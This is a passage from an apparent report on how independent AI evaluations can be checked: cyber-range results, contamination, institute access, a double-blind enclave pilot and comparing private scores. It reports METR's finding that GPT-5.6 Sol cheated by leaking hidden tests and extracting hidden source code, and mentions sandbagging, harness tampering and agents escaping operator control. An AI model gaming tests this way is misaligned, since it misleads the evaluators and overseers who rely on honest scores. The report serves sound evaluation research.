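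In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The Decoder adds that Anthropic had given the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the April result understated the capabilities of the model some organisations were already using.

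Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a real improvement. The Wilson interval is 11 to 60 percent for 3 out of 10, and 31 to 83 percent for 6 out of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't prove it. In April, the model got stuck on that range's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

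For some purposes the exact success rate hardly matters, because an attacker can try many times and one complete success is enough to show that the model can carry out the attack. The rate matters much more for measuring how fast models are improving, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate. More attempts at the same range would narrow the interval, but the institute would still have results from only two tasks, and repeating them couldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

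Repeated tests on one range can also contaminate later ones, because the record of a successful attack is in effect an answer key. If Mythos Preview ran on Anthropic's servers in April, those servers had received three complete solutions to The Last Ones before the institute tested the newer checkpoint. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept or trained on these solutions, and the terms of access may well forbid it.

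The Cooling Tower result is some evidence against this explanation. No model had finished that range before the newer checkpoint did, so no complete solution existed to train on. A model that had only memorised The Last Ones would not have gained much on Cooling Tower, unless the two ranges have a lot in common.

The institute also reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. Its post didn't include the number of these tasks, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. The margin could be as large as 19 percentage points either way with 20 tasks, or about 9 with 100. The 2024 report on Sonnet, which was more than 45 pages long, gave the number of tasks at each main level. A short post is easier to read and quicker to produce than a report of that length, but its results are harder to check.

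### When anyone can download the model

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The UK institute, AISI, found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

Published weights remove several of the usual doubts. Everyone can get the same file, so it is clear which model the institute tested. The institute can run the model on its own machines, which keeps the tasks away from the developer, and can take as long as it likes. A sceptic can also run the model on public hacking tasks and see whether the lag is similar there.

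A sceptic still can't get the institute's private tasks. Anyone else who wants to repeat the measurement on a closed model needs the agreement of both the developer and the test's owner. With an open model, the owner could arrange a full replication alone by lending the tasks and harness to another institute.

Such a replication would be worth having, because a lag measured in months is sensitive to the harness. Suppose the best closed models gain 5 points a month on a set of tasks. If a poorly suited harness lowers the score of DeepSeek's model by 10 points, the model will seem two months further behind than it is. The institutes admitted to tuning their harness for Claude in 2024, and testers who work mostly with American models could easily do the same without noticing.

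A US government test of a Chinese model would need this check even more, because the White House has declared that its goal is continued American leadership in AI. The center could address suspicions of bias by including enough public tasks for others to rerun. If the Chinese model lagged by about as much on the public tasks as on the private ones, readers would have some reason to trust the private result.

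NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, with its sequestered data, could also test an open-weight model without the data ever leaving NIST.

### Tests of their own, not the developers'

All the capability results above come from public benchmarks or the institutes' own tasks, not from reruns of the tested companies' private suites. They also can't directly contradict a company's private score, because they are on a different scale. For example, Anthropic's score of 0.613 for Opus 4.6 on its research suite and AISI's result of 16 out of 32 steps for the same model could both be right or both be wrong.

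An institute would be well placed to do such a rerun because it already has contracts with the companies, secure computers, and staff who handle dangerous material. Like an embedded evaluator, it could report whether the rerun reproduced the score without publishing any of the tasks.

The institutes have limited time, and running their own tasks is usually a better way to judge how dangerous a model is than rerunning the developer's suite. A rerun would reproduce the developer's blind spots, while tasks designed by government specialists may reveal a danger that the company never thought to test for.

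The institutes' own suites raise the same doubts as anyone else's. The UK's cyber tasks are easier to mark than FrontierMath's problems, because a flag is either right or wrong, but a broken server or a missing instruction can still make a task impossible. The UK institute found such faults in 2024 by reading its own logs. Having an outside reviewer read a random sample of those logs would also be useful.

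In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published results from DualChem, a private set of 600 chemistry questions that it had built with the US center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The roughly 30 models that Scale tested got about half of the questions right on average, and the best got about 67 percent right.

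With 600 questions, chance accounts for less than 4 points either way on the best score, far less than on the UK's 47 tasks. Scale's Max Fenkell stressed that the data is "held out", so models can't have seen it. That is true for the first round, but if Scale ran any closed models on their developers' servers, DualChem is already semi-private. Scale helped write the questions and also sells data to some of the developers whose models will be tested on them. It may keep the two businesses well apart, but the conflict of interest remains even though the center has made the test a government one.

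### Who decides whether a test takes place

In September 2026, news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico's report relied on two anonymous sources, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. A letter from the UK institute that month gives firmer support for part of the story. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released its model Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

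On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the country had secured access to the latest models before release and said the UK institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing a US policy, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that Narayan did not name every model under test. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

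A British law requiring testing before a model went on sale would end the UK institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill. It would help less if the US government forbade a company to send a model abroad, because the UK could then keep the model off its own market but still couldn't test it.

The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, reports that the US center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

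Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a result. But a center that answers to the White House, even informally, is less independent of the president's policy than its place inside a standards institute suggests. The president has opposed restrictions on the companies the center tests.

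The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and the Associated Press says Congress began asking about those reports in August. The center still publishes other work. In October it issued guidance, with two security agencies, on handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for public comments on a draft from the center about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Advice on running good tests is useful to other evaluators, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a company's score is right.

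Gaps like these make the published results harder to interpret. When an institute has published no report on a model, it may have lacked access, run out of time, found nothing of interest, or found something that someone preferred to keep quiet. Both institutes could make such gaps easier to interpret by announcing each test when it begins, as METR was free to do with its reviews of Anthropic. Security is seldom a reason to hide that a test took place, even though it is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack.

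## The double-blind pilot of 2026: testing a model without showing it the questions in advance

When outside testers run a closed model on its developer's servers, they expose their tasks to the developer. Even with a zero-data-retention agreement like ARC Prize's, they can't check that the developer deletes the tasks. The alternative is for the developer to give testers the model's weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case where an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights to protect a test.

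Bucknall and colleagues define this problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

or in words, when each needs something that the other wants to keep secret. Neither would need the other's secret if a sealed machine ran the model on the questions and released only the results.

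### What the partners did

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test on such a machine. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with private data, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the work. MLCommons supplied unreleased prompts from AILuminate, its safety benchmark. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, used those prompts for the first evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see their prompts.

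The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google called it "frontier class", which is something of an overstatement. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for 13 months.

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. A developer who knew the prompts in a safety test like this could train its model to refuse those requests while similar ones still worked.

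Nobody published a score, though MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale quantitative results. The pilot showed that the procedure could work, but left the public no better informed about the model's safety. This fits AVERI's stated purpose. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its founder, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote that the goal of its planned audit pilots was "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

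### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so a cloud operator who opened the machine and read that memory would find only scrambled data.

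Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the prompts to Google, so the evaluator also needs to know which program is running. Attestation provides this information through hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint completely. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

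The evaluator sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The evaluator compares the hashes with the ones it expects and uploads nothing unless they all match.

To know what to expect, the evaluator needs software with public source code and a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. Without this, the evaluator can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer there. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection, but they don't claim that enclaves remove the need for trust.

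They also speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own harness, because the hashes would no longer match. But the procedure they describe hashes software only as it loads, so this doesn't follow. They themselves warn that an administrator with login access might change the code after the chip had signed the report. To catch later changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the run.

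### The seven steps

An enclave on its own protects one customer from a cloud operator. A double-blind test has two customers who also need protection from each other, and the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* is meant to provide it:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the test prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch the enclave off.
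3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed list of hashes and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit closely together, each party can upload a fake model or fake test for the other to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real material and code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

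Step 6 is awkward because the parties must approve code that they can't fully read. But even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which come from public software libraries and reveal nothing secret. The proposed solution is a tool called syft-restrict, which checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the prompts.

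The model's owner worries instead about theft of the weights. The evaluator's code handles them inside the enclave, so a dishonest evaluator could try to smuggle pieces of them out in the results. A strict limit on the size of the results would help, because a table of a few hundred scores can't hold a model of many gigabytes.

*Double Blind Evals* gives two accounts of what left the enclave. Its overview diagram shows the evaluator receiving only aggregate figures, but its description of the experiment says that AVERI decrypted the prompts and the model's answers, and that AVERI's staff judged the answers. The second account is probably closer to what happened, since the staff couldn't have judged answers they hadn't seen. The answers also had to stay hidden from Google, because an answer often reveals the question. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,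 frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

### Google's role as both developer and cloud operator

Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the prompts also controlled the machines. This did not by itself defeat the method, because enclaves are designed to protect customers from the cloud operator. But AVERI had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires.

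Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with public components would have taken more engineering than the project could take on. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or have the tool check it against the list. Trask and colleagues disclose this and say that AVERI accepted it. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine rather than over a network. This blocks the most obvious route for data to leave the machine, but code that nobody outside Google has read could contain another.

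The operating system had a similar problem. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact files because the build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the approved software.

There is no evidence that Google looked at the prompts, and it had little reason to cheat on a test of an old budget model. The temptation would be greater if a test could delay the launch of a flagship model. Isaac and colleagues think the method will be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by government bodies, where a leak would do much more harm than in the pilot.

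An earlier trial used a cloud operator that was not a party to the test. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK institute ran an evaluation with OpenMined on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) explains that the participants used stand-ins for a private model and a private test. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

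Google could repeat the Gemini test on another company's cloud. AVERI would no longer have to trust Google as the operator, but Google would have to place its weights on a competitor's machines and trust the enclave to protect them. Its willingness to do so would be good evidence of how secure it thinks enclaves are.

Researchers have broken enclaves before. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions side channels, active attacks and memory aliasing. In a side-channel attack, someone infers a secret from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. In memory aliasing, the attacker makes the processor treat two addresses as the same memory. An operator with physical access to the machine is well placed to try these attacks. Attestation helps once a weakness is known, because the signed report lists the software and firmware versions and the evaluator can refuse a vulnerable one.

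*Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part in the pilot, and half of them, including the lead author, list Google as an affiliation. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. According to MINT Research, Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI does accept free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers. These ties don't make the technical account wrong, and the paper is open about its weaknesses. But a team with no stake in the project could provide stronger evidence by trying to extract planted prompts from the same setup.

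### Cost and speed

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5 percent, which would add less than three minutes to a one-hour evaluation. The figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Trask and colleagues don't report how long the pilot took or what it cost.

They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. The 2024 trial supports this. Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. The model and test were tiny and public, so a company's lawyers and security staff would need far longer to approve a real evaluation. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards, which could make some of this paperwork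 routine.

The Gemini pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but larger models will need more hardware. The parameters alone of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, would fill 25 such chips. The enclave would then have to cover a cluster, and Trask and colleagues warn in their account of the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information.

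### Publishing a fingerprint of the tasks

Hashes are also useful without an enclave. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital letter, the string starts with 185f8db3. Nobody can recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash.

Before the test, the invented company whose model solved 25 of 40 tasks could put the tasks, answer key and grading rules into one file and publish the file's fingerprint, which is called a hash commitment. A vetted reviewer who later reads the file can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. If the company has dropped three tasks that its model failed, the fingerprints won't match. To cheat, the company would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, which would take around $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer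 can make.

A short file needs extra protection. If the company published the hash of a single answer that was a whole number below a million, anyone could hash every candidate and find the match almost instantly. To prevent this, the company can add a long random string to the file before hashing it and reveal the string only to the reviewer. The company can also hash each task separately, each with its own random string. It can then release one task and prove that the task belonged to the suite without exposing the others.

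A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed. The tasks may still be bad, and the company may have tested the model on something else. It could also publish fingerprints of several versions in different places and later point to the most convenient one, so readers should accept only fingerprints from a single dated list. Honest corrections also change the fingerprint. When Epoch repaired FrontierMath's faulty problems and answer keys, it would have had to publish a new fingerprint with its notes on the changes.

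An enclave can connect the file to the score. The approved code could hash everything it receives, and the chip could sign a record of the form

$$\big(H(\text{weights}),\; H(\text{tasks}),\; H(\text{code}),\; \text{score}\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Anyone could then check that this score came from this combination of model, tasks and code, without seeing any of them. Many uses of enclaves are mainly about secrecy, but *Attestable Audits* also makes use of their ability to prove that a computation ran as described.

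The pilot does not seem to have gone this far. The signed report covered the software, but Google sent the weights into the enclave after the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* mentions no fingerprint of the weights or the prompts, so AVERI apparently had to trust Google that it was testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As a rough check, AVERI could have sent some harmless public prompts to both the enclave and the version that Google sells, and compared the answers.

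### Cryptographic proofs and trusted intermediaries

Enclaves are one of several technologies for computing on secret data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also lists secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs, neither of which depends on a chip manufacturer.

In secure multi-party computation, each side splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking shares and sends one to the other side. For example, an evaluator could split 5 into 812 and −807, keep the first and send the second to the company. The company learns nothing from −807 alone. The two sides can add secret numbers by adding their shares, but to multiply two secret numbers they have to exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so this method is much slower than an enclave.

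Rajore and colleagues built both approaches into *TRUCE*, their system for private benchmarking. They reported that enclaves added negligible overhead and described the overhead of the cryptographic version as tractable. The choice therefore depends on how much extra computing the parties will accept to avoid trusting the hardware.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would publish a fingerprint of its weights, run the test itself, and attach a mathematical proof that the answers came from a model whose weights match that fingerprint. Others could check the proof without seeing the weights, which would address doubts about which model was tested. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that the two proposals they examined assume the company can see the whole audit, so the evaluator's questions would not stay private. Generating the proof also takes far more computing than running the model.

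A neutral intermediary that held both the model and the test could avoid most of this setup. NIST's *AITE FAQ* describes one such arrangement, called sequestered testing. Bucknall and colleagues expect these arrangements to be politically difficult, because companies would have to give up some control and everyone would have to agree that the intermediary was unbiased. A company that won't give its weights to a government could still agree to use an enclave.

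### Which of the seven doubts remain

| Doubt | What a double-blind run can establish | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faulty tasks or answer keys | Nothing | AVERI's staff judged the answers, with no published outside check |
| 2. Whether the test measures what its name implies | Nothing | AILuminate's known limits still applied |
| 3. Contamination | That this run did not expose the prompts | The prompts were unused, but some of Google's code went uninspected |
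| 4. The model's identity | Which weights ran, if the code hashes them | AVERI apparently relied on Google's word |
| 5. Harness and budget | The exact code and settings | Both parties approved the setup, though AVERI couldn't read all the code |
| 6. Choosing the best of several runs | The number of runs, if the enclave logs them | The partners published no count |
| 7. Scoring and arithmetic | That the agreed grading program ran | AVERI graded the answers itself |

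A double-blind run can make faulty tasks harder to find. Anthropic's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42 to 95 percent partly because one of the company's researchers could read the tasks and see why the grader had rejected good answers. Under double-blind rules, a developer would see a low score and have no way to find the cause. The evaluator would need separate reviewers to look for mistakes, since the people who know the model best could not see the tasks.

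The evaluator may also bring out less of what the model can do. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by the organisation now called METR. Anthropic felt it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Practising on a fake test, as in step 4, would help with technical problems such as broken tools, but much less with choosing the best way to approach the real tasks.

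AILuminate uses artificial prompts and looks at single replies instead of long conversations. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also warns of substantial uncertainty, caused partly by errors in the AI models that normally grade the answers. In the pilot, AVERI's staff did the grading instead, so even if AVERI had published a score, readers could not have compared it directly with other models' AILuminate results.

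Keeping the prompts secret doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and announcing only the best. MINT Research notes that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 equally good versions took a 40-task test, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the figure estimated earlier for repeated runs. The best would beat the average by about 13 points, or five tasks, even though no developer had seen a question. An evaluator that must approve every run can prevent this, but only if it limits the number of attempts or publishes all the scores.

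The method helps least when the developer wrote the test, as the invented company did. An enclave could still produce a signed record of the model and code behind the score of 25 out of 40. But no record of the final run can show whether the company had trained the model on its own tasks.

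## Comparing private scores across laboratories

Suppose an auditor with full access confirms that one company's model solved 25 of the 40 tasks in its private suite. A second auditor confirms that a rival's model solved 20 of 40 tasks in the rival's own private suite. Both scores are accurate, but a customer can't use them to tell which model is better, because the rival's tasks may be harder.

Even if the two suites were equally hard, the 12.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 11 points. Writing more tasks would reduce the standard error but wouldn't make the suites equally hard.

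### How true scores come apart

Companies' scores can differ even when they all have the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks, but OpenAI reported results on only 477 of them. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A model that solves 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70 percent. If it failed all 23 of the tasks that OpenAI left out, it would score 73.4 percent on the other 477.

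The number of attempts allowed can matter far more. A model that has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt scores 20 percent if the tester averages ten attempts. If the tester counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, as the US and UK institutes did in their 2024 headline figures, the same model scores $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent.

Token budgets also differ. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK test on simulated networks in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, and differences in harness may also explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3.

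With two private suites, readers learn of such differences only if the companies mention them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

The scoring rule can matter more than any of these, even when one independent evaluator runs the whole test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite of software tasks and found that the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

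METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. The result therefore depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
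| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | The model would have succeeded without cheating |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

The standard rule, which counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, is strict because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. Counting them as successes is too generous, since copying an answer is poor evidence of being able to work it out. Excluding them makes a model look better than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

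The rule has such a large effect because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves 15 honestly, fails 15 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 37.5 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 62.5 percent if cheating counts as success. METR's results imply a slope of about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. With that slope, METR's formula gives horizons of roughly 7, 16 and 37 hours for these rates, so a disagreement over a quarter of the attempts changes the horizon more than fivefold.

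The rule also affects the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other rules would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. OpenAI's playbook describes a milder case from earlier in the year, when GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR's reviewers disqualified successes achieved by cheating.

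METR has to detect cheating before it can correct for it. It says it flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and that several people then review them. A company that skipped this step on its own suite would report the equivalent of GPT-5.4's uncorrected 13 hours, while a rival that checked would report the equivalent of the corrected 6.

Agreeing on a scoring rule wouldn't make scores fully comparable. METR believes that harness prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often a model cheats. If one company's prompt warns against shortcuts and another's doesn't, the same model could get different scores from the two companies under the same rule.

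When the independent measurement of Sol failed, METR had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the company had shared with it. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone.

### When several institutes run the same test

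Governments have tried to find out how closely separate teams' results agree when the teams cooperate. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same examples. Yet the US team measured 96.4 percent, the UK team 94.8 and the Singapore team 89.9. The teams then exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the discrepancy to their token limits and the way their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2 percent, a difference of about 83 of the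 1,319 test questions.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK team got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The scores differed because the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the US team had tested a better model.

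Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on whether results change with the language of the test. The network described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third, which dealt with AI agents. For its cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models on two hacking tests, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They started from shared settings, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time. The exercise therefore measured the effect of each setting, not how much scores differed between institutes.

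The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, the report's Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 percent on Cybench, both of which test hacking. If one company used tasks like Intercode's and another used tasks like Cybench's, each could truthfully publish a "cybersecurity score", but the same model would score about six times as high at the first company.

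Most other changes made little difference. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model mostly repeated itself. This is consistent with the UK result on larger budgets, since a stronger model may make better use of the extra tokens. But it means nobody can apply a standard budget correction to someone else's score.

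Using the same settings didn't always make the test conditions comparable. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected Model E much more than Model F. Seah and colleagues suspect that this was because two other settings already limited the variety of Model F's output. In their summary of the findings, they describe Model F as the more sensitive model, apparently by mistake.

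Faults in the Intercode test affected the models unequally. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A better model could have worked around many of these problems, so not all of the failures were unfair. But if a private suite has similar faults, a rival's model may lose more points to them than the owner's model, because the owner has had more reason to investigate its own model's failures.

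### Standards for harnesses and reports

In a guide completed in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to always mark every model's answers in the same way. Testers can also use the same prompts and settings for every model to compare them under equal conditions, or adjust them for each model to find out how much it can do.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between kinds of claims. To show what a model can do, a tester should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To show that one model outperforms another, the tester should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. By this standard, two companies that each use their own best setup have made two claims about capability, and readers shouldn't treat their scores as a controlled comparison.

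OpenAI recommends that reports describe the exact system tested, the budget, the number of attempts and the cost. They should also explain how the testers looked for cheating, contamination, refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A suite's owner could publish nearly all of this without exposing its tasks, so keeping the tasks secret is not a good reason to leave it out.

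Some of OpenAI's advice also serves its own interests. OpenAI suggests its open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex. OpenAI's models may have an advantage over other companies' models in software that OpenAI built.

The network's guide is hard to apply to small suites. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to tune prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score. The invented company would have only 8 to 12 of its 40 tasks for the score. With 12 tasks, a score near 62.5 percent would have a margin of error of about 27 points either way. The guide says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A company with 40 expensive tasks would probably do better to tune on public ones.

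The guide also leaves out most of what is specific to testing agents, although agents caused the trouble with Sol and Astra. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

### Letting outsiders run the tests

Better reporting helps readers notice when two scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. A proposal from May 2026 would have outside bodies run all the evaluations that companies publish when they release a model. A company would submit a nearly final version at least a week before release, and the outside body would commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company wanted its own harness used, the outside body would run the evaluations with both that harness and a standard one, and report both scores.

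Under the proposal, companies would also give their private suites to the outside body, which would keep the tasks secret and could run them on other companies' models. The testers would ideally be nonprofits with a mix of funders, without depending on any one of them, and AI companies would have no seats on their boards. The proposal is modeled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars.

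One objection is that this testing takes time and money. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A week's notice would therefore barely be enough for this suite, even if nothing went wrong. As of May 2026, METR had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it cites limited capacity as a reason for gaps in its coverage. The network's guide acknowledges that outside evaluators often have little money, but does not specify which of its recommendations they should follow first.

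Outsiders may also elicit less from a model than its developer can. The 9-point spread on SQuAD2.0 shows how much prompting can affect scores even on a simple reading test, and evaluators can make many more mistakes when testing agents. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and says it now gives evaluators specific guidance. For Sol, it sent METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness.

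This kind of help improves the measurement of one model but can distort comparisons between models. If OpenAI sends a detailed guide and another company sends nothing, OpenAI's model may score higher partly because the tester had better instructions. Publishing a standard score next to the company's preferred one, as the proposal suggests, would let readers see how much the help changed the score.

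### Putting two suites on one scale

Companies can make their private scores more comparable without adopting the same tasks. If several models take both suites, their results show how much harder one suite is than the other. Testing experts use the same method to compare students who sat different exams, and call it item response theory. A common version assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

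$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

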